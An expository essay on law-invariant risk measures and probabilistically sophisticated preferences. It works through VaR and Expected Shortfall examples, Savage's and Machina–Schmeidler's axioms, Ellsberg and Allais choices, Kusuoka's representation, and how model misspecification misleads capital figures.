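# Law Invariance and Probabilistic Sophistication under Model Uncertainty

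## What law invariance and probabilistic sophistication require

A law-invariant risk measure gives the same value to any two financial positions with the same probability distribution. A position's distribution depends on the probabilities used, so law invariance always refers to one probability model, the reference model. Decision theorists, who study choice under uncertainty, call nearly the same property probabilistic sophistication. A person with probabilistically sophisticated preferences cares how likely each outcome is, not which events bring it about.

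Law invariance lets an analyst ignore nearly everything about a position except its distribution, which data can help to estimate. For that reason, Shen, Van Oosten and Wang (2024), in *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures*, treat it as the feature that makes risk measures usable in practice. But the reference model may be wrong, and even a good one usually rests on better data for some events than for others. Theorists disagree about whether two losses with the same distribution under the model should then still be treated equally, and several families of theories now relax the requirement in different ways.

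### States, positions and the reference model

A state is a full description of how things turn out, and an event is a set of states, such as those in which a certain borrower defaults. A position is a function that assigns an amount of money to every state. Shen and colleagues follow the convention that positive amounts are losses and negative amounts are gains.

The reference model P is a probability measure. It assigns every event a number between 0 and 1, and when events cannot happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Each position X has a law, or distribution, under P, which consists of the probabilities P(X ≤ x) for every amount x. Two positions can have the same law but lose money in entirely different states.

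Positions A and B each lose 100 if a certain event happens and nothing otherwise, and the two events are different. P assigns 2% to both events, so A and B have the same law: a loss of 100 with probability 2% and no loss with probability 98%. But long records fix the probability of A's event at 2%, while the records for B's event are short and the candidate models put its probability anywhere from 1% to 5%. Shen and colleagues describe a similar pair, made up of losses on an ordinary property insurance portfolio and losses on a stock with a short price history.

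Theorists usually also assume that P is atomless, meaning that every event of positive probability contains events of any smaller probability. A model based on a random number between 0 and 1 is atomless, unlike one based on a single coin toss. Without some condition of this kind, law invariance may not restrict anything. Suppose there are only two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. No two positions then have the same law. For example, losing 10 only in the first state has a different law from losing 10 only in the second. Every rule is therefore law-invariant in this model.

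### Value-at-Risk, Expected Shortfall and coherence

A risk measure ρ assigns a number ρ(X) to each position X. This number is usually interpreted as the capital that the holder must set aside before a supervisor will accept the position.

Value-at-Risk (VaR) at the 97.5% level is the smallest loss level that X does not exceed with a probability of at least 97.5%:

VaR(X) = min { x : P(X ≤ x) ≥ 0.975 }

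For position A, P(A ≤ x) is zero for every negative x and jumps to 98% at x = 0. Since 98% exceeds 97.5%, the VaR of A is 0, and the same calculation gives 0 for B. VaR therefore requires no capital for either position, although each can lose 100. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, count it among the serious deficiencies of VaR that it can miss very large losses beyond the threshold.

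Expected Shortfall (ES) is the average loss over the worst 2.5% of cases. Write q(s) for the quantile of X at s, which is simply the VaR of X at level s. Liebrich (2026), in *A unifying perspective on the collapse to the mean for law-invariant functionals*, defines ES as the average of the quantiles above the chosen level:

ES(X) = (1 / 0.025) × ∫ q(s) ds, with s running from 0.975 to 1

The quantile of A is 0 up to s = 0.98 and 100 above it. The worst 2.5% of cases therefore consist of two percentage points with a loss of 100 and half a point with no loss:

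ES(A) = (0.02 × 100 + 0.005 × 0) / 0.025 = 80

This is less than the average loss when a loss occurs, which is 100, because losses fill only four fifths of the worst 2.5%. An equivalent formula, which Shen and colleagues use, avoids quantiles:

ES(X) = min over x of { x + E[(X − x)⁺] / 0.025 }

Here E is the expected value under P, and (X − x)⁺ is the amount by which the loss exceeds x, or zero if it does not. For A and any x between 0 and 100, the expression in braces equals x + 0.02 × (100 − x) / 0.025, which is 80 + 0.2x. This is smallest at x = 0, and values of x outside that range give more than 80, so the ES of A is 80. B has the same law and hence the same ES.

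| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if its event happens | 100 | 100 |
| Probability of the event under P | 2% | 2% |
| Probability across the candidate models | 2% | 1% to 5% |
| VaR at 97.5% under P | 0 | 0 |
| ES at 97.5% under P | 80 | 80 |

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, prescribes ES at this level for market risk. One reason for preferring ES to VaR is that ES is a coherent risk measure. Coherence consists of four axioms, here with losses positive:

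- Monotonicity: if X loses no more than Y in every state, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Cash invariance: a certain extra loss of c raises the capital by c, so ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c.
- Subadditivity: a merger of two positions creates no extra risk, so ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for every λ ≥ 0, so a position twice the size needs twice the capital.

VaR violates subadditivity, and A and B are an example if their events cannot happen together. Each has a VaR of 0, but together they lose 100 with probability 4%, so P(A + B ≤ 0) is only 96% and the VaR of the pair is 100. The ES of the pair is also 100, which is less than the sum of the individual ES values, 80 + 80 = 160.

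The minimum formula shows why ES always passes this test. Let x and y be the minimising values for two positions X and Y. The excess of X + Y over x + y is at most the excess of X over x plus the excess of Y over y. Putting x + y into the formula for X + Y therefore gives at most ES(X) + ES(Y), and the minimum, ES(X + Y), is no larger.

### Law invariance

Law invariance is a separate requirement. A risk measure ρ is law-invariant under P if

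X and Y have the same law under P ⟹ ρ(X) = ρ(Y)

Equivalently, ρ(X) = R(law of X) for some function R defined on distributions. R assigns to each distribution the risk of any position that has it, and law invariance guarantees that all such positions have the same risk. VaR and ES are law-invariant because their formulas use only the probabilities P(X ≤ x). Any other law-invariant measure must also give A and B the same capital.

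VaR is law-invariant but not coherent, and a measure can also be coherent without being law-invariant. Suppose a supervisor picks a stress event with probability 10%, say a sharp rise in interest rates, and charges each position its expected loss given that event. This rule satisfies all four axioms. If A's event lies wholly inside the stress event and B's wholly outside it, the charge is 100 × 0.02 / 0.10 = 20 for A and zero for B, although the two laws are equal.

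Law invariance also allows many different attitudes to risk. A sure loss of 2 and position A have the same mean loss, but ES is 2 for the sure loss and 80 for A. Liebrich calls a measure expectation-based if it depends only on the mean. Every such measure is law-invariant, but some law-invariant measures, such as ES, are not expectation-based.

### Probabilistic sophistication

Machina and Schmeidler (1992), in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, wanted to separate a person's beliefs about events from her attitude to risk. Earlier derivations of probabilities from choices used axioms that also imply that the person maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the outcomes. Machina and Schmeidler derived the probabilities without requiring her to maximise expected utility, and the preferences they obtained are called probabilistically sophisticated.

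The objects of choice in this literature are acts, functions from states to outcomes, which are the same thing as positions when the outcomes are losses. In the compact definition of Strzalecki (2011), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Variational Preferences*, preferences are probabilistically sophisticated if some atomless probability measure q exists such that

f and g have the same law under q ⟹ the person is indifferent between f and g

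Epstein and Zhang (2000), in *Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events*, write the property as U(f) = W(law of f under q), where U(f) is the utility of an act f. The person uses q to turn the act into a lottery, a list of outcomes with their probabilities, and then ranks lotteries by W. This formula has the same form as ρ(X) = R(law of X).

Law invariance and probabilistic sophistication differ in where the probabilities come from. A risk manager starts with a P that a statistician has estimated or an expert has supplied, and then picks a risk measure. A decision theorist infers probabilities from choices, so if a person would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she is taken to think the first event more likely. The Machina–Schmeidler axioms are conditions under which a single probability q fits all her choices.

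So a person can violate law invariance under P and still be probabilistically sophisticated. Suppose she believes that B's event has a 3% chance. She will ask for more capital for B than for A, which violates law invariance under P, but she may well treat risks with the same law under her own q alike.

Definitions also differ on monotonicity. Epstein and Zhang, following Machina and Schmeidler, require that W respect first-order stochastic dominance. In terms of losses, one law dominates another if, for every amount x, it gives at least as high a probability of losing no more than x. They concede that this has nothing to do with the use of probabilities as such, and Strzalecki's definition leaves it out. The choice matters even for standard risk measures. A bank that ranks positions by ES under P is probabilistically sophisticated by Strzalecki's definition but not by the stricter one, which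 requires strict preference when dominance is strict. A position that loses 100 with probability 3% strictly dominates one that also loses 50 with a further probability of 10%, yet both have an ES of 100.

Weak monotonicity, a less demanding assumption, says that a person finds one position at least as good as another if it loses no more in every state. Shen and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, law invariance and respect for first-order dominance are equivalent. Respect for dominance implies law invariance because two positions with the same law weakly dominate each other, so the person must be indifferent between them. For the converse, an atomless P makes it possible to rebuild two positions, keeping their laws, so that the dominant one loses no more in any state.

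Liebrich (2022), in *Are Reference Measures of Law-Invariant Functionals Unique?*, points to two further differences. Probabilities derived from choice axioms need only be additive over finitely many disjoint events, while the reference model in risk measurement is also additive over infinite sequences of them. This difference does not affect A and B. Liebrich also counts uniqueness of the probability measure as part of probabilistic sophistication, but neither the definition of law invariance nor Strzalecki's wording requires it.

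The reference model is usually unique without further assumptions. According to Liebrich, a monotone measure on all bounded positions that is law-invariant under two different atomless models can depend only on the smallest and largest possible values of a position. The largest possible loss is such a measure, and it equals 100 for both A and B under every model that gives their events positive probability. VaR and ES at 97.5% are not such measures, so each has only one reference model. A bank that doubts P therefore cannot resolve its doubt by requiring its ES to be law-invariant under both P and a rival model.

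### Ellsberg's two urns

To show that no probability measure fits a person's choices, one needs several choices that imply conflicting probabilities. The standard example comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). The known urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The unknown urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, in proportions you don't know. You name an urn and a colour, draw one ball from that urn, and win $100 if the colour matches.

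Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the known urn both when the prize was on red and when it was on black. Let r be the probability of red in the unknown urn. If the person wants the better chance of winning, her choice on red implies r < 1/2, and her choice on black implies 1 − r < 1/2, so r > 1/2. No value of r satisfies both. Changing the probability of red in the known urn from 1/2 to some other k does not help, since the two choices then imply k > r and k < r.

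The argument does not use expected utility. It rules out every preference of the form W(law of f under q) with W monotone. Monotonicity is needed because someone who preferred a 50% chance of $100 to both a 30% chance and a 70% chance could make both choices while believing that r = 0.3. Few people have such tastes.

Ellsberg posed the bets as hypothetical questions, mostly to economists and decision theorists, and gave them time to reconsider. Laboratory tests came later. He was challenging the axioms for rational choice proposed by the statistician L. J. Savage, and he reported that Savage himself violated them and stood by his choices on reflection. A minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours. No probability fits that pattern either, by the same algebra with the inequalities reversed.

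The urn example applies directly to A and B. Let A′ be the position that loses 100 unless A's event happens, and B′ the position that loses 100 unless B's event happens. A person who dislikes B more than A may think that B's event is the likelier one. If she also dislikes B′ more than A′, she would have to think that B's event is the less likely one, so she is not probabilistically sophisticated. She might have both preferences if she considers the worst candidate model for each position. B then loses with probability 5%, against 2% for A, and B′ loses with probability 99%, against 98% for A′.

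### Ambiguity and misspecification

The unknown urn has 101 possible compositions, from no red balls to 100, and one of them is certainly right. A person who faces this urn faces ambiguity, because she has several candidate models and does not know which is true. Misspecification, by contrast, means that the model in use is wrong, or that every candidate model is wrong.

Authors do not always distinguish these terms. Shen and colleagues use "ambiguity" as another name for model uncertainty in general. Epstein and Zhang follow the economist Frank Knight in separating situations with probabilities from situations without them, and call the first risk and the second ambiguity. They classify events as either risky or ambiguous, with no separate category for the possibility that every model on a list is wrong.

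For position B, the distinction between misspecification and ambiguity depends on which models the bank considers. Suppose the true probability of B's event is 4%. A bank that uses only P, which gives 2%, has a misspecified model. A bank that considers the whole range from 1% to 5% includes the true probability and faces only ambiguity. If the true probability is 8%, both banks are misspecified, because even the wider range excludes it. Position A is an idealised benchmark for both, since even a long record determines a probability only if the future resembles the past.

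## The case for treating equal distributions alike

Treating equal distributions alike requires probabilities from which to compute those distributions. Decision theorists who defend the property therefore first show that a person whose choices meet a few plausible conditions already acts as if she had assigned every event a probability. Risk managers take the probability measure P as given and have the more practical reason that they can estimate a law-invariant risk measure from past losses and check it against later ones.

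### Savage's axioms

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), L. J. Savage assumed only that a person has preferences among acts. He then imposed axioms on those preferences, six of them when every act has finitely many outcomes:

- P1 (ordering): she can compare any two acts, and if she likes f at least as much as g and g at least as much as h, she likes f at least as much as h.
- P2 (the sure-thing principle): if two acts have the same outcomes on some event, her preference between them does not depend on what those shared outcomes are.
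- P3 (monotonicity): a better outcome on an event makes the act better, unless she treats the event as impossible.
- P4 (weak comparative probability): if she would rather stake one prize on E than on F, she would do the same with any other prize.
- P5 (non-triviality): she is not indifferent between all outcomes.
- P6 (small-event continuity): if she prefers f to g, then for any outcome x she can divide the states into finitely many events so small that putting x on any one of them, in either act, does not reverse her preference.

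P1 rules out preferring f to g, g to h and h to f. A person with those preferences would pay a little for each exchange and end up where she began. P1 also requires her to compare every pair of acts, which is harder to defend. John Maynard Keynes, for one, thought that some pairs of probabilities cannot be ordered. P3 and P4 separate tastes from beliefs, so that how good a prize is and how likely an event is do not affect each other. The case for P6 is that ten coin tosses divide the states into 1,024 events, and a clear preference should survive a change of outcome on just one of them. But P6 excludes anyone who finds an outcome so terrible that she would accept no chance of it, however small.

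P2 is the most famous of the six. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* paraphrases it as the principle that a person comparing two acts ignores the states where both have the same consequences. Her choice makes no difference in those states, so it is hard to see why they should influence it.

Savage derived probabilities from a person's choices between bets. By P4, which event she prefers to bet on doesn't depend on the prize. By P2, if she would rather bet on E than on F, and G overlaps neither, she would also rather bet on "E or G" than on "F or G", since both new bets win on G. P6 then lets us divide the states into any number of equally likely events, say 1,000. If she finds A's event at least as likely as 20 of these together but less likely than 21, its probability lies between 2% and 2.1%. Finer and finer divisions determine the probability exactly.

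Savage's axioms also imply that the decision maker maximises expected utility. Epstein and Zhang report that critics say his theory delivers "too much" for this reason.

### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais published in 1953 a pair of choices that separates expected utility from the use of probabilities. Machina (2003), in *States of the World and the State of Decision Theory*, gives the usual version. To see the role of P2, suppose that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize:

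| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| a2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| a3 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| a4 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

The most common choices in experiments are a1 over a2 and a3 over a4. Acts a1 and a2 both pay $1 million on tickets 12 to 100, and replacing that prize with nothing turns a1 into a4 and a2 into a3. P2 therefore requires anyone who chooses a1 over a2 to choose a4 over a3. In terms of a utility function u, the first choice implies 0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0), and the second implies the opposite inequality.

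Yet nothing here is unclear about the probabilities, which everyone knows. A person who makes both choices may simply dislike losing certainty. Suppose she values a lottery by

W = (chance of at least $1 million)² + (chance of at least $5 million)²

Then a1 is worth 1 and a2 is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, so she prefers a1. In the second pair, a3 is worth 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02 and a4 is worth 0.11² = 0.0121, so she prefers a3. The 10% chance of $5 million adds 0.01 in both pairs. Reducing the chance of winning anything by one percentage point lowers the value by 0.0199 when she starts from certainty, but by only 0.0021 when she starts from 11%.

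This W depends on nothing but the distribution of prizes, and it rises whenever the chance of at least $1 million or at least $5 million rises. She is probabilistically sophisticated, with 1% for each ticket, although no utility function fits her choices. (Finance has a family of rules that transform probabilities in this way, the distortion risk measures, which are a special case of Choquet integrals.)

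### Probabilities without expected utility

Machina and Schmeidler kept P1, P3, P5 and P6, dropped P2, and replaced P4 with a stronger axiom, P4*, called strong comparative probability. Suppose a person must put a better prize on one of two disjoint events, E and F, and a worse prize on the other, with the outcomes in all remaining states fixed. If she prefers to have the better prize on E, P4* requires her to prefer this for every other pair of prizes and every other arrangement of the remaining outcomes.

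P4* is appealing because the two acts it compares differ only in which event carries the better prize. Whatever her attitude to risk, her choice should depend only on which event she thinks more likely, and that judgment should not depend on the size of the prizes or the outcomes elsewhere. P2 covers much more. In the Allais table, it applies to a choice between $1 million on eleven tickets and a mixture of nothing and $5 million on the same tickets, which is a comparison of risks. P4* does not apply there, because a2 is not a1 with two prizes swapped.

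For bets with two prizes, P4* can replace P2 in Savage's derivation. Suppose she prefers betting on E to betting on F when the fixed arrangement puts the worse prize on G. By P4*, she must still prefer E when the arrangement puts the better prize on G. She therefore prefers betting on "E or G" to betting on "F or G", and the probabilities follow as before.

Her indifference extends from bets to positions. If she considers A's event and B's event equally likely, then the part of A's event outside B's is as likely as the part of B's event outside A's. She is indifferent about which of these two parts carries a given prize or loss, and by P4* she stays indifferent whatever happens elsewhere. Position A loses 100 on the first part and nothing on the second. Swapping these two outcomes turns A into B, so she is indifferent between A and B. With more outcomes the argument requires more swaps, and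 sometimes an event must be split first, but a finite number of swaps turns any act with finitely many outcomes into any other with the same law.

According to Chew and Sagi's *Event Exchangeability* (2005), the five axioms are equivalent to probabilistic sophistication with a continuous W that respects stochastic dominance, and the probability measure is unique. In their sequel, *Bayes without Bernoulli* (1994), Machina and Schmeidler argue that the essence of Bayesian rationality is to assign probabilities to events, combine them correctly and update them properly, and that expected utility is not part of it.

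P4* does exclude the preferences that Ellsberg described. Machina discusses another of Ellsberg's urns, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most subjects prefer $100 on red to $100 on black when yellow pays nothing. When yellow also pays $100, most prefer black to red, because "black or yellow" certainly covers 60 balls. P4* forbids this reversal because the outcome on yellow is the same within each pair of bets. Defenders of the axiom consider the reversal a mistake, since a yellow ball gives the same result whichever bet the subject takes. Opponents reply that yellow matters because a payoff on it makes up for not knowing how many balls are black. The whole dispute about unequal treatment is over whether yellow should matter in this way, and the derivation of probabilities doesn't settle it.

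#### Weaker axioms

Several authors have asked whether P4* assumes too much. Grant, Özsoy and Polak (2008), in *Probabilistic sophistication and stochastic monotonicity in the Savage framework*, point out that it contains a separability similar to that of P2, the axiom Machina and Schmeidler had set out to avoid. They derive probabilistic sophistication using Savage's original P4 and a weakened form of P2.

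Sarin and Wakker (2000), in *Cumulative dominance and probabilistic sophistication*, take a shorter route. A probability measure that fits all two-prize bets need not fit acts with three prizes, because someone might rank all two-prize bets by probability and still care which event brings an intermediate prize. Sarin and Wakker rule this out with an axiom called cumulative dominance. It says that if, for every outcome x, a person thinks "x or better" at least as likely under f as under g, then she likes f at least as much as g. They also assume a version of the sure-thing principle for two-prize bets only, along with P1, P3, P5 and P6. They anticipate the complaint that cumulative dominance is nearly the conclusion itself, and answer that axioms should be easy to understand and test, and that a long proof is no virtue. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but a person who doubts the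 conclusion will hardly find the axiom more persuasive.

Chew and Sagi weaken the axioms furthest. They consider a person who ranks lotteries by their mean and, between lotteries with equal means, prefers the smaller variance. She uses nothing but probabilities, yet she violates P6: when two acts have the same mean, a slightly worse outcome on a tiny event is enough to reverse her choice. So Chew and Sagi do without continuity, and call two disjoint events exchangeable if she never minds swapping their outcomes, whatever happens in the other states. They need three axioms:

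- No infinite sequence of disjoint events exists in which each is exchangeable with the next, unless she treats them as impossible.
- Of any two disjoint events, one contains a part that is exchangeable with the other.
- If two disjoint events are exchangeable and one of them grows by a further event that she doesn't treat as impossible, no part of the other is exchangeable with the enlarged one.

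These conditions hold if and only if a unique probability measure of a suitable kind represents the decision maker's comparisons of events. She is then indifferent between any two acts with the same law.

The second axiom is the one that Ellsberg's subjects violate. They would rather bet on red than on the whole of black, so no part of black is exchangeable with red. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", so no part of red is exchangeable with black. Weakening the other axioms therefore means the case for probabilities assumes less, but it doesn't make the case more persuasive to someone who accepts Ellsberg's pattern.

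### Estimation, testing and dominance

A risk manager who has a model can justify law invariance without axioms. *Eliciting Reference Measures of Law-Invariant Functionals* (Liebrich and Wang, 2026) gives the usual practical reason, which is that law invariance allows standard statistical analysis. If a bank has recorded 1,000 daily losses on a portfolio and treats each as equally likely, it can estimate VaR and ES without knowing what caused any of the losses. Its estimate of VaR at 97.5% is the 26th largest loss, because 975 of the losses are no larger, and its estimate of ES at the same level is the average of the 25 largest.

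The supervisor's rule in the previous section, by contrast, charged each position its expected loss given a rise in interest rates. The bank cannot estimate that charge from a list of losses alone. It must also know on which days interest rates rose, and it needs enough such days. If the supervisor changed the stress event, the bank would have to start again with different days.

The bank can also backtest its forecasts by comparing them with later results. If its VaR is right, losses should exceed it on about 2.5% of days, or 25 days in 1,000. If the days are independent, the standard deviation of this count is about 5, so 45 such days would be strong evidence that the model understates the risk. Basel's capital formula raises the charge for a bank with too many such days. ES is harder to test, since the size of the losses beyond VaR matters as well as their number, but the test still needs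 only forecasts and realised losses. All of this assumes that later losses come from the same distribution as earlier ones, and is much less useful if they don't.

As noted in the previous section, a monotone law-invariant measure respects first-order stochastic dominance, so it can sensibly rank positions that lose money in different states. Let position C lose 100 on an event of probability 1% that lies outside A's event. C is worse than A in some states and better in others, so monotonicity alone does not rank them. But if P is atomless, the bank can pick a part of A's event that has probability 1%. Let C* lose 100 on that part only. C* never loses more than A, so its capital is no higher. C has the same law as C*, so ρ(C) = ρ(C*) ≤ ρ(A). With ES at 97.5%, the capital is 40 for C and 80 for A.

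The supervisor's stress rule can break this ranking. If the stress event contains C's event and no part of A's, the rule charges 10 for C and nothing for A, although C is half as likely as A to lose the same amount. A defender of law invariance would see this as a plain error, but a supervisor who worries particularly about rises in interest rates might accept it.

### Kusuoka's representation

If a measure is both coherent and law-invariant, its form is very restricted. The mathematician Shigeo Kusuoka showed in 2001 that every such measure is a supremum of mixtures of ES:

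ρ(X) = sup over m in M of ∫ ES_s(X) m(ds), with s running from 0 to 1

Here ES_s is Expected Shortfall at level s, so ES_0 is the mean and ES_1 is the largest possible loss. M is a set of probability weightings of the levels. Each m in M gives a weighted average of the ES_s, and the measure is the largest of these averages.

For a small example, let M contain two sets of weights. The first gives half its weight to the mean and half to ES at 97.5%; the second puts everything on ES at 90%. Compare position A with a position D that loses 30 with probability 10%:

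| | Position A | Position D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 2 | 3 |
| ES at 97.5% | 80 | 30 |
| First mixture | 41 | 16.5 |
| Second mixture (ES at 90%) | 20 | 30 |
| Capital: the higher of the two | 41 | 30 |

The first mixture determines the capital for the rare large loss, and the second the capital for the frequent small one. If M contains a single mixture, the result is a coherent distortion risk measure.

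The theorem applies to bounded positions under an atomless P. Kusuoka also assumed the Fatou property, a continuity condition under which the capital for X is no more than the limit of the capital for uniformly bounded positions that converge to X. Later work showed that this assumption is unnecessary because law-invariant convex measures have the property automatically, as Liebrich and Wang note.

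The supervisor's stress rule illustrates why ES appears. A coherent measure with the necessary continuity is the highest expected loss over some set of probability models. The stress rule uses a single model, P conditional on a particular event of probability 10%, and it charged 20 for A and zero for B. To make the rule law-invariant, the supervisor must allow every event of probability 10%. For each position, the worst such event contains the position's entire loss event, so both charges become 100 × 0.02 / 0.10 = 20, which is ES at 90%.

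Any other model in the set works in the same way. Suppose a model multiplies P's probabilities by 4 on an event of probability 10% and by 2/3 everywhere else. Law invariance again allows every event of that size, so the worst case puts the factor of 4 where the losses are. For A this gives 4 × 0.02 × 100 = 8. The mixture of two thirds of the mean and one third of ES at 90% also gives 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 20 = 8. A model with more than two factors gives a mixture of more than two levels.

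So a coherent law-invariant measure includes many models, but only in complete families. If it includes a model in which B's event is twice as likely as under P, it must also include one in which A's event is twice as likely, despite the long records for A.

The condition that P be atomless matters here too. Liebrich and Wang use the two-state model of the previous section, in which every rule is law-invariant, and a measure that equals the loss in the state with probability 1/3. This measure is coherent, but it assigns 0 to a position that loses 1 only in the other state, even though the position's mean loss is 2/3. Every ES is at least as large as the mean, so no mixture of them can give 0.

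### A single reference model

Anyone who adopts VaR or ES also commits to one reference model, as reported in the previous section. Liebrich's proof shows why, and the idea applies to A and B.

Suppose a bank wants its charges to be law-invariant under P, which gives both events probability 2%, and also under a rival model Q, which gives A's event 2% and B's event 3%. Law invariance under P requires the same capital for A and B. Law invariance under Q requires the same capital for B and any other loss of 100 that has probability 3% under Q. By Lyapunov's theorem, some event has probability 3% under both models. A loss of 100 on that event needs the same capital as B, and therefore the same as A. So the bank charges the same for a loss of 100 whether its probability is 2% or 3% under both models, whereas ES at 97.5% is 80 in the first case and 100 in the second.

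One can repeat the step from 3% upwards because, as long as P and Q differ, there are events at every probability level to which Q assigns a higher probability than P does. The probability of the loss can therefore rise as close to 100% as one likes without changing the capital, so the capital depends only on the size of the loss.

If the two models disagree about which events are possible, even that disappears. Suppose an event N has probability zero under Q and 10% under P. Under Q, the bank may set a position's losses on N to zero without changing its capital. Under P, it may then divide the remaining states into nine events of 10% each, move the losses from one of them onto N, and leave zeros behind. Under Q, it may set the losses on N to zero again. After nine rounds the position is zero everywhere, so every position needs the same capital as no position, which is impossible for a cash-invariant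 measure.

Liebrich concludes that in such cases "the reference measure cannot be uncertain". By the same result, if an insurer and a reinsurer both use ES but with different models, no common model will make both of their measures law-invariant, so the firms do disagree about probabilities.

### Recovering the model from the capital figures

Because the reference model is unique, the capital figures determine it. Liebrich and Wang imagine a supervisor who prescribes ES but does not know which model a bank uses. For an event E whose probability is no more than 2.5%, the ES at 97.5% of a loss of 1 on E is

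ES(1 on E) = P(E) / 0.025

The supervisor can therefore find the probability by multiplying the bank's figure by 0.025. For position A, scaled down to a loss of 1, the figure is 0.8, so the probability is 0.8 × 0.025 = 2%.

The formula fails for larger events because ES cannot exceed the loss itself. A loss of 1 on an event of probability 10% has an ES of 1, from which the formula gives a probability of only 2.5%. The supervisor can correct this by splitting the event into pieces and adding up their ES figures. Two pieces of 5% have an ES of 1 each, and their sum gives 5%. Four pieces of 2.5% have a sum of 4, which gives the correct 10%, and eight pieces of 1.25% have the same sum, 8 × 0.5 = 4. The supervisor cannot know beforehand how small the pieces must be, but the sum stops growing once they are small enough. Over the whole state space it settles at 40, which is 1/0.025, so the supervisor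 can also work out the ES level.

Now suppose that the bank reports an ES of 100 for position B, and 60 for each of two positions that lose 100 on a different half of B's event. Each half then has probability 0.6 × 0.025 = 1.5%, so the bank's model gives B's event 3%. If the bank claims to use P, which gives the event 2%, the supervisor can tell that the claim is false. The method also works when the supervisor doesn't know whether the figures are law-invariant. It produces the only possible candidate for the reference model, and if any two positions have the same law under that candidate but different capital, the figures are not law-invariant.

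VaR at 97.5% needs a different method. A loss of 1 on an event has a VaR of 1 if the event's probability exceeds 2.5%, and 0 otherwise, so the supervisor learns only whether each event's probability exceeds 2.5%. Splitting an event into small pieces tells the supervisor even less, because the VaR of each piece is 0 and so is the sum.

Liebrich and Wang recover the probabilities by repeatedly halving the threshold. Take position A, whose event has probability 2% and whose VaR is 0. The supervisor looks for a partner event that is no more likely than A's event but exceeds the 2.5% threshold when combined with it. VaR figures are enough to check both conditions. The partner is no more likely if every further event that takes it over the threshold also takes A's event over. If such a partner exists, A's event must have a probability above 1.25%, half the threshold. An event of probability 1%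 outside A's is such a partner. The same test shows for every event whether its probability exceeds 1.25%, and the supervisor can repeat the procedure with that threshold to reach 0.625%, and so on.

After four halvings, the threshold is 0.15625%. A's event can be divided into at most 12 disjoint pieces that each exceed it, so its probability is more than 12 × 0.15625% = 1.875%. After seven halvings, the maximum number of pieces is 102 and the bound is 1.99%. In the limit, the supervisor obtains exactly 2%, and also learns the level of the VaR. But both procedures require the capital figure for every event. Liebrich and Wang leave open how a supervisor could carry them out with the reports that banks file.

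## How a wrong model misleads a law-invariant risk measure

### From the data to the capital figure

To calculate capital for a position, a bank first estimates the position's distribution and then applies a risk measure to the estimate. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, call this two-step process a risk measurement procedure. They point out that most of the theory of risk measures assumes the distribution is known, whereas a bank has only an estimate of it.

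Suppose that A's event happened 200 times in 10,000 recorded periods, while B's happened twice in 100. Both frequencies are 2%, so the bank estimates the same distribution for A and B, and every law-invariant measure gives them the same capital. The capital doesn't reflect the length of each record because the measure uses only the estimated distribution. But B's record is weak evidence that the true probability is 2%. If it were 5%, there would still be a 12% chance of seeing the event no more than twice in 100 independent periods. If it were 1%, there would be a 26% chance of seeing it at least twice. A's longer record practically rules out both values.

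By the formulas of the previous section, a loss of 100 with probability p has an ES of 4,000 × p, up to a maximum of 100, and a VaR that jumps from 0 to 100 once p exceeds 2.5%. For B this gives:

| True probability of B's event | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 40 |
| 2% (the value under P) | 0 | 80 |
| 2.5% | 0 | 100 |
| 3% | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 100 | 100 |

If the true probability is 5%, VaR should be 100 instead of 0, and ES should be 100 instead of 80. Both measures equal 100 once the probability exceeds 2.5%, because the worst 2.5% of cases then consist entirely of losses of 100. If the model's probability and the true one are both below 2.5%, the error in ES is proportional to the error in the probability. The error in VaR is always either 0 or 100.

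### Choosing the position that looks safest

Errors in both directions do not cancel out over many positions if a manager uses the figures to choose between positions. Suppose three positions each lose 100 with a true probability of 2%, and a model estimates these probabilities as 1%, 2% and 3%. The estimates are right on average, and they give ES figures of 40, 80 and 100. A manager who minimises ES takes the position with the figure of 40, although its true ES is 80.

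The problem gets worse when there are more positions to choose from. If the model is equally likely to give each position 1%, 2% or 3%, independently of the others, a single position has a one-in-three chance of an estimated ES of 40. The chance that the lowest estimate is 40 rises to 70% with three positions and 98% with ten. The true ES is 80 in every case. If the manager knew that the lowest estimate came from a short record, she could distrust it, but a law-invariant measure cannot take that into account.

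A VaR limit can also lead the manager to choose positions whose risk is sensitive to small errors in the model. Suppose she sells insurance against events, earns more for likelier events, and must keep her VaR at zero. She will insure an event to which the model gives a probability of exactly 2.5%. If the true probability is 2.6%, her VaR is 100. Her ES is 100 in both cases. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, found that in many simple optimisation problems, minimising VaR generally leads to positions that are sensitive in this way, while minimising ES does not. The robustness of ES to small errors is little help with the three positions above, because an error of one percentage point is not small when the probability is 2%.

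### Sensitivity to small errors

Cont and colleagues use a precise definition of robustness. They measure the distance between two distributions by the Lévy distance. If F(x) and G(x) are the probabilities of losing no more than x, the distance is the smallest d for which

F(x − d) − d ≤ G(x) ≤ F(x + d) + d for every x

Two distributions are close if shifting losses slightly, or moving a little probability any distance, turns one into the other. Let C be the set of distributions the bank considers plausible. An estimator is C-robust at F if replacing F by a sufficiently close G in C changes the estimator's distribution only slightly, for all large enough samples. Cont and colleagues prove that a historical estimate, which gives every past loss equal weight, is robust in this sense exactly where the risk measure is continuous.

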